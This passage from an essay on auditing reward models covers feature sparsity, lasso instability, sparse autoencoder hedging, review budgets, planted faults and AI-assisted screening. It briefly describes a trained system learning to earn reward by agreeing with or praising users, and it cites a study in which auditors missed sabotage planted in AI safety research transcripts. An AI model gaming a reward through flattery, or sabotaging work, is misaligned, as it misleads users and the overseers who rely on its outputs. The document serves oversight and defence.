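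| Income, "Other" | 271 | 19.05% |

Results for 31 or 11 people could easily be due to chance. But removing race from the dense reoffending model had a similar effect, raising the error by 0.10% overall and by 6.08% for Asian defendants. A feature that matters only to a small group does little for average accuracy, so a method that selects the features that improve average accuracy most may leave it out.

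The same could happen to a reward feature such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". It would be inactive on almost every response, and dropping it would barely affect accuracy on a general set of comparisons. The system would then get no specific reward for this advice in the few conversations that call for it.

Sparsity wasn't always harmful in these experiments. Chang and colleagues also generated data from known patterns and scored how well each method recovered them in the worst case, from 0 for the worst method to 100 for the best. The sparse version averaged 22.8 and the dense version 38.1, but a different method that uses a form of lasso, and also relies on relatively few features, had the highest average, 53.8. The way a method chooses its features may therefore matter more than the number it keeps.

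### Why the chosen features can change

Suppose the invented model had another feature, "praises the user", that almost always appeared together with "agrees with the user". If the pair needed a total weight of 0.8, the L1 penalty would be the same whether the model put 0.8 on agreement, 0.8 on praise, or 0.4 on each. Small chance differences in the training data would then determine which feature gets the weight. An auditor might question "agrees with the user, 0.8" in one version of the model and find "praises the user, 0.8" in the next, even though the two versions would score nearly all ordinary responses alike.

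Statisticians call a selection method stable if it picks the same features from different samples of the same kind of data. Nouraie and colleagues note that the lasso becomes unstable when features are correlated. If an irrelevant feature is closely correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to distinguish it from them, no matter how much data is used.

Repeating the selection on many random subsets of the data and keeping the features selected most often doesn't solve this. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) proves that when two features are equally good stand-ins for the same underlying quality, the lasso tends to pick either one with equal probability. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) describes a simple model with two such features and a less important third one. As the amount of data grows, the lasso selects each of the two about half the time and the third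 almost every time. A developer who kept only features selected in at least 60% of runs would drop both of the more important ones.

Pruning a dense model by weight can go wrong in a similar way. If training splits the weight evenly between agreement and praise, each gets 0.4, and a cut-off of 0.5 removes both. The developer has then deleted a combined effect of 0.8, which would have passed the cut-off as a single feature.

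Nouraie and colleagues make the lasso more stable by first ranking the features with a method that allows for correlations, then multiplying the penalty on each one by

1 − 1/rank

The top feature gets no penalty, the second gets a 50% penalty and the tenth gets a 90% penalty, so the same features are likely to be selected each time. Whether they are the right ones depends on the ranking. For an audit, it may be safer to keep both "agrees" and "praises" and show them as a group.

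Correlations also cause trouble when a developer makes a sparse autoencoder's dictionary smaller. Chanin and colleagues showed that if the dictionary has too few places for all the features in the data, the autoencoder mixes correlated ones together. In an artificial example with two features and room for only one, the autoencoder learned the first feature plus a component of the second about a quarter as large. They call this hedging, and it happens because the mixture gives a lower error than an accurate representation of one feature.

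Hedging occurred in autoencoders trained on a small language model, with dictionaries from 128 to 65,536 features. It was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 or fewer features, and didn't disappear even in the largest. The number of active features had only a minor effect on it. So a short dictionary may give an auditor features that are harder to interpret, whereas reducing the number of active features seems to do less of this harm.

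Very large dictionaries have the opposite problem, called absorption. A feature for US cities may not activate for New York because a more specific feature activates instead. An auditor who approved a penalty on "medical advice without a warning" might not realise that the penalty doesn't apply to advice about one drug.

### Conditions for a useful cut

No one in these experiments audited a reward model, so the conditions below are predictions. Researchers could test them by planting faults in a reward model.

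Cutting features should help most when the cut applies to the reward itself. In the invented example, the pruned table removes the length fault when it is used as the deployed model, but hides the fault when it is only a summary. A test could give auditors the full table, the pruned summary or the pruned model, and count the faults left in the reward after their review. The results of Chang and colleagues suggest that other features may carry the effect of a deleted one, so the test should also train a system on the pruned reward and check whether its answers still get longer.

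The remaining labels also have to be accurate. Precision predicted trust far better than sparsity did in the bird experiment, and a vision–language model's four strongest concepts were still mostly wrong. But accurate labels might make people more trusting without helping them find errors. To test this, researchers would need to include responses that the reward model scores wrongly and measure whether auditors catch them.

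When a developer cuts the list of reward features, repeating the cut on a new sample of comparisons should leave roughly the same list. If the list changes, the auditor's approval may apply only to one version of the model. Replacing "agrees" with "praises" could cause a system to learn to praise users without agreeing with them, even if the change seems harmless in the training data because the two nearly always occur together. A fair test would include responses that have one feature without the other.

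Rare cases need a separate check, because average accuracy can hide a loss among 271 people in a dataset of 32,561. The developer can compare the dense and sparse models on each type of request and restore a feature where the gap is large. This only covers the types someone thinks to check, and results for small groups are noisy. The developer could also search for the responses on which the two models disagree most, without naming groups in advance, but a person would still have to judge which model was right.

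The benefit probably depends on the auditor's task. A short list should make it easier to predict a score or to see why one response won. It may help less with detecting errors, since people who saw only two weights corrected the apartment model least, though warnings might make up for that. A short list is least likely to help auditors find a missing feature, because they can't easily tell whether the developer removed it or never measured it. Giving auditors the names of the deleted features would be a simple way to test whether that can be fixed.

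## Setting a budget for human review

At ten minutes per feature, one person would need about 10,900 hours to review a dictionary of 65,536 features, or roughly six years of full-time work. A developer with a few weeks has to choose which features people read closely, which they sample and which they leave to software. The earlier findings suggest a procedure for choosing, although nobody has tested it on a reward model. The figures in this section are illustrations based on assumptions, including the ten minutes, and a developer should replace them with measurements from a short trial.

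### Choosing what to read first

A review should start with the faults that would do serious harm. A reward for dangerous medical advice is unacceptable even if it affects only one conversation in a million, whereas a slight preference for bullet points may not matter. For each serious fault, reviewers can search the feature labels and write responses that ought to expose it. Before they see the dictionary, they should also list the features the reward needs, so they can check whether any are missing.

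The remaining features need an order. When the score is a weighted sum, as in the reward model of Zhang and colleagues, a computer can take many pairs of realistic responses to the same prompts and average the gap each feature creates between their scores:

importance = average of |weight × (value on response A − value on response B)|

In the invented pair, the gaps are 3.0 for facts, 1.6 for length and 0.8 for agreement. Reviewers who read only the top two features would cover 4.6 of the 5.4 points, or 85%, but would skip agreement, the feature most likely to reward flattery. They should therefore also read any feature linked to a serious fault, wherever it ranks.

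There are far too many possible pairs of features to test them all for interactions, so reviewers have to test the ones they suspect. To find out whether extra length counts for more when an answer is true, a reviewer can write four versions of one answer and compare their scores:

interaction = (long and true − short and true) − (long and false − short and false)

The result is zero for the invented model. The test can still be worthwhile for a weighted sum if a neural network measures the features, because padding an answer might also change the network's value for "facts correct".

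### What a random sample can show

Reviewers can only sample most of a large dictionary. Suppose a share p of the features is faulty, and a reviewer who reads a faulty feature notices the fault with probability d. The chance of finding no fault in n randomly chosen features is (1 − pd)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − pd)

If reviewers never miss a fault, finding none in 299 features gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% are faulty. If reviewers notice only 60% of faults, they need to read 498 features for the same confidence.

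| Share of faulty features to rule out | Features to read, perfect detection | Features to read, 60% detection | Hours at 60% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 17 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 | 832 |

These figures apply only if reviewers find no faults in the sample. If they find one, they need a sample of 473 instead of 299 to support the same claim, even if they detect every fault.

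Even if a sample of 299 features contains no faults, 1% of the 65,536 features could still be faulty. That is 655 features, and any of them could be serious. The chance that the sample includes one particular feature is less than half a percent, so sampling can show that ordinary faults are uncommon, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a single dangerous one exists.

The calculation treats a feature that decides thousands of comparisons the same as one that is almost never active. A developer can instead draw features with probability proportional to their importance. If the reviewer detects every fault, 299 draws with no faults would then give 95% confidence that faulty features account for less than 1% of the total importance. That may be a more useful claim about the reward, but weighting the draws this way makes the sample even less likely to include a rare feature.

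Uneven sampling can also help choose which texts a reviewer reads for each feature. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) asked online workers whether images showed the concept that supposedly activated a unit in a vision model. Checking one explanation against every image, with three workers per image, would have cost about $600. The study instead used a cheap model to guess which images were informative, showed those more often, and corrected the result for the uneven sampling, which cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 30. A better way of combining the workers' answers saved another factor of five. Together, the two changes reduced the estimated cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720.

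### Adding reviewers

If one reviewer notices a faulty feature with probability 0.6, the chance that at least one of two reviewers notices it is

1 − 0.4² = 0.84

The 0.84 probability that at least one of two reviewers finds a particular fault assumes that their misses are independent. They are much less likely to find every fault. With five faulty features, they find them all with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42.

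| Reviewers per feature | Chance of catching one fault | Chance of catching all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

A second reviewer is most useful for the features at the top of the ranking, where missing a particular fault would be harmful. For the random sample, it takes less work to have one person read each feature. Using two reviewers per feature would reduce the sample from 498 features to 356, but would require 712 reviews instead of 498.

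The 0.84 also assumes that one reviewer's objection is enough to flag a feature, which produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound features, two together flag 19%. Someone then has to recheck all of those features.

Requiring a majority would reduce false alarms, but it can make rare faults harder to catch. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes missed even more. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

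p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote of three is less likely to be correct than a single vote whenever p, the chance that a single vote is correct, is below 0.5. For a cancerous cell, p is 0.489, so a vote of three would lower the chance of a correct answer to 0.484. More votes would lower it further, because the majority is usually wrong about a cancerous cell.

A developer can instead estimate how likely a fault is from the number of people who flagged it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that their workers gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, and combined the answers using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If 1% of features are faulty and three reviewers each have that error rate, a feature that all three flag has a 75% chance of being faulty, while one that only two flag has a 6% chance. A 6% chance may still justify a second look if the suspected fault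 is serious, but it doesn't justify changing the reward immediately.

Reviewers share blind spots, which makes a second reviewer less useful. Suppose half of the faults are easy and half are hard, and a reviewer has a 0.9 chance of noticing each easy fault and a 0.3 chance of noticing each hard one. One reviewer catches 60% of the faults on average. Two catch 99% of the easy faults but only 51% of the hard ones, for an average of 75%, compared with 84% if each reviewer had an independent 60% chance of catching every fault. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-assisted auditors fully identified planted flaws 17% of the time and that 48% of the flaws were missed by every auditor. Adding a second auditor raised the average score only from 21.9% to 33.9%. Reviewers with different backgrounds might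 share fewer blind spots than two people with the same training.

### Measured times and agreement

Ten minutes per feature is a cautious assumption. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability experts check AI-written explanations of features in an ordinary language model. For each feature, the experts read texts that activated it, decided whether the explanations fitted, and if not, looked for the reason. They also compared pairs of features that seemed to divide one concept arbitrarily. Each expert worked for about two hours, and together they made 473 judgements, averaging 47 seconds per judgement. One of the researchers later spent about two minutes per feature labelling 233 of the features more carefully, with help from a language model.

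| Time per feature | Sample of 299 | Sample of 498 | Dictionary of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 seconds | 4 hours | 7 hours | 856 hours |
| 2 minutes | 10 hours | 17 hours | 2,185 hours |
| 10 minutes | 50 hours | 83 hours | 10,923 hours |

No study has timed the review of a reward feature, but it should take longer than checking the feature's explanation. The reviewer also has to look at the feature's weight and typical values, decide whether the reward should depend on it, and think about what a system might do to earn more reward from it.

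The experts in the study by Kim and colleagues agreed only moderately, with each pair scoring between 0.48 and 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained. Reviewers agree more when the question is simpler. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers judged whether an AI agent's interpretations of 40 features were plausible, and agreed on 92.5% of them (kappa 0.83). When they had to choose a more detailed label, agreement fell to 70% (kappa 0.58). A review form could therefore begin with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the reward should depend on this feature at all, and ask for a diagnosis only when the answer is no.

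Agreement doesn't show how many faults reviewers miss. To measure that, a developer needs some features with known faults.

### Planting known faults

Reviewers may miss faults partly because faults are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe experiments in which making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for rare targets as high as 30% among radiologists and 95% among baggage screeners. These people were searching images, so applying the results to reward features is an inference, but a reviewer who has just approved 200 sound features in a row is in a similar position.

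Airports try to counter this by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with students looking for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each one, improved detection on the ordinary displays without significantly increasing false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the average detection rate rose from 68% to 76%.

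The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When people searched for both T and O but every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding the O. An audit that plants only excessive weights may therefore not help reviewers notice wrong labels. A developer could raise the weight on "agrees with the user" from 0.8 to 2.0 in one review copy, swap two labels in another, and use a grader that marks false statements as correct in a third. These copies must stay separate from the reward that trains the system.

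It probably helps to give feedback only on the planted features. As Caruso and colleagues explain, several earlier experiments found that feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report rare targets, because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead began to count more things as targets. Reviewers might similarly start flagging harmless features, so a developer should track false alarms as well as misses.

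Epping and colleagues tested a similar approach with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. These images were mixed with others that had known answers, which determined participants' feedback and prizes. When 20% of the cells with known answers were also cancerous, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels. Raising the share to 50% reduced misses but increased false alarms.

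Some participants gave a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no. The researchers then used the known images to correct for the crowd's tendency to guess too low:

ln(new odds) = α × ln(old odds) + β

The known images determine α and β. If α is 1 and β is 1.1, a stated probability of 30% becomes 56%. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, nine-person votes missed 28% of cancerous cells. When people gave probabilities and the researchers corrected both the individual and the pooled answers, the crowd missed about 9%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. A reviewer who puts the chance of a fault at 30% therefore gives more useful information than one who just approves the feature.

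Planted faults can also be used to estimate the detection rate in the sampling formula. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 74%. At 46%, the sample would have to include 650 features instead of 498. Planted faults may be easier to notice than real ones, so the rate for real faults could be lower still. Since planting faults makes reviewers more alert, a rate measured this way doesn't apply to a review without planted faults.

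These experiments measured the effect of rarity but did not measure how quickly attention fades over a working day. A developer could check for fading by spreading the planted faults evenly through the day. If a reviewer catches 15 of 25 in the morning but only 9 of 25 in the afternoon, shorter sessions would be worth trying.

Reviewers don't reliably notice their own lapses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote code. They readily spotted faulty code when a test failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while remaining highly confident. In earlier interviews by the same team, one regular AI user said they checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

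### What AI screening saves

Language models can label features far more cheaply than people can. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 to process 540 features, $5 for writing explanations and $45 for scoring them. At that rate, processing a dictionary of 65,536 features would cost about $6,100. If experts spent ten minutes on each feature at $70 an hour, the rate Kim and colleagues paid, the same dictionary would cost about $765,000.

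AI judgements often match human ones on narrow questions. In *From Input to Output*, the agent's own scores agreed with one researcher's verdict on 38 of 40 features and with the other's on 37, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a test that needs no written labels. They showed people and language models five short texts, four of which activated a feature, and asked for the odd one out. People were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Features that were easy for people were usually also easy for the best-matching model (correlation 0.84).

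That test could help sort features by clarity. About one in seven were so unclear that people scored below 30%. A reviewer shouldn't just discard these, because an unclear feature with a large contribution is a problem for an audit. Paulo and Belrose also found that texts that only weakly activated a feature were harder to judge, so a label that fits the strongest examples may fit the rest poorly.

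Screening by score alone can miss most of the features that have no coherent pattern. Kim and colleagues sorted features using fixed cut-offs on AI-generated scores. Of the features with no coherent pattern in their 233-feature reference set, this method found only 10% and passed 58% as well explained. The experts' sessions found between 67% and 87%. But each expert labelled only about 100 features by hand before software extended their judgements to all 16,384. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the hand labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the software's labels 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set reflects one researcher's judgement and contains many hard cases, so the gap may be smaller across the whole dictionary.

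AI help can also mislead reviewers. One of the three experts read the AI's summaries before the texts that activated the feature, and later had to reverse three judgements. The two who read the texts first did not have this problem. Labels can be wrong, too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a feature that responded to Italian concepts but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". Reviewers should see the texts first, just as they should judge a response before seeing its score.

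AI screening is probably most useful for choosing what people read. Suppose 655 of 65,536 features are faulty, and a language model flags 5% of the dictionary, or 3,277 features, including 80% of the faulty ones. A person who reads all the flagged features and notices 60% of the faults would find about 315. The same person reading 3,277 randomly chosen features would find about 20. About 16% of the flagged features would be faulty, compared with 1% of the whole dictionary, and this higher rate might also make the reviewer less likely to miss faults.

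The combined process would still miss more than half of the faults, because 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.48. The language model might also miss one kind of fault every time, particularly if the same model wrote the labels, so reviewers need a random sample of the features it didn't flag. They also have to decide what the reward should value and whether it lacks an important feature, because label accuracy scores don't measure either.

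### A worked budget

The table shows a possible budget for two reviewers and a dictionary of 65,536 features. It assumes that reviewers take ten minutes on each feature they review, catch 60% of the flawed ones, and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones.

| Task | Amount of work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top features | 100 features, both reviewers | 33 |
| Sample the rest | 498 features, one reviewer each | 83 |
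| Test suspected interactions | 15 tests at 20 minutes | 5 |
| Read planted faults | 50 for each reviewer | 17 |
| Recheck false alarms | About 69 features | 12 |
| **Total** | | **150** |

This is about two weeks' work for each reviewer. Searching for serious faults would take extra time, depending on how many there are. If reviewers need only two minutes per feature in the trial, the total falls to about 34 hours, and the developer could use the time saved for a larger sample or a third reviewer for the top features.

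Planted faults would make up about one in eight of the features each reviewer reads. That share is somewhat lower than the one in six displays that Becker and colleagues added, but far higher than the 1% of real features assumed to be faulty.

### When training changes the outputs

A ranking based on outputs from before training can quickly go out of date. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 0.8 points, but only 2% of responses do it. The feature's average contribution is 0.016, so it ranks low. If the system learns to agree in 60% of its responses, the average rises thirtyfold to 0.48. This example is predicted from how training works rather than measured, but reviewers should expect this kind of change.

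The original review of that feature may no longer be valid either. Reviewers judged the feature from texts that activated it before training, and the system may have since learned to activate it in a different way. For example, a feature that once responded to careful explanations might now respond to a stock phrase that appears in them.

Before training starts, it can help to make a second ranking that multiplies each feature's weight by the highest value the feature has reached on any text, including texts written to trigger it. Compared with ranking by average contribution, this moves rarely active features with large potential rewards up the list. It can't account for values that no text has yet produced, so the developer also needs to check the features again during training.

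At each checkpoint, a computer can score new outputs and rank the features again, and both reviewers can read the features that are new to the top 100. If 20 features enter each time, a checkpoint takes just under seven hours, and five checkpoints add 33 hours to the budget. The reviewers should also compare some earlier and later responses without seeing the scores. If the scores keep rising while the reviewers increasingly prefer the earlier responses, the developer should stop training and look for the features responsible.
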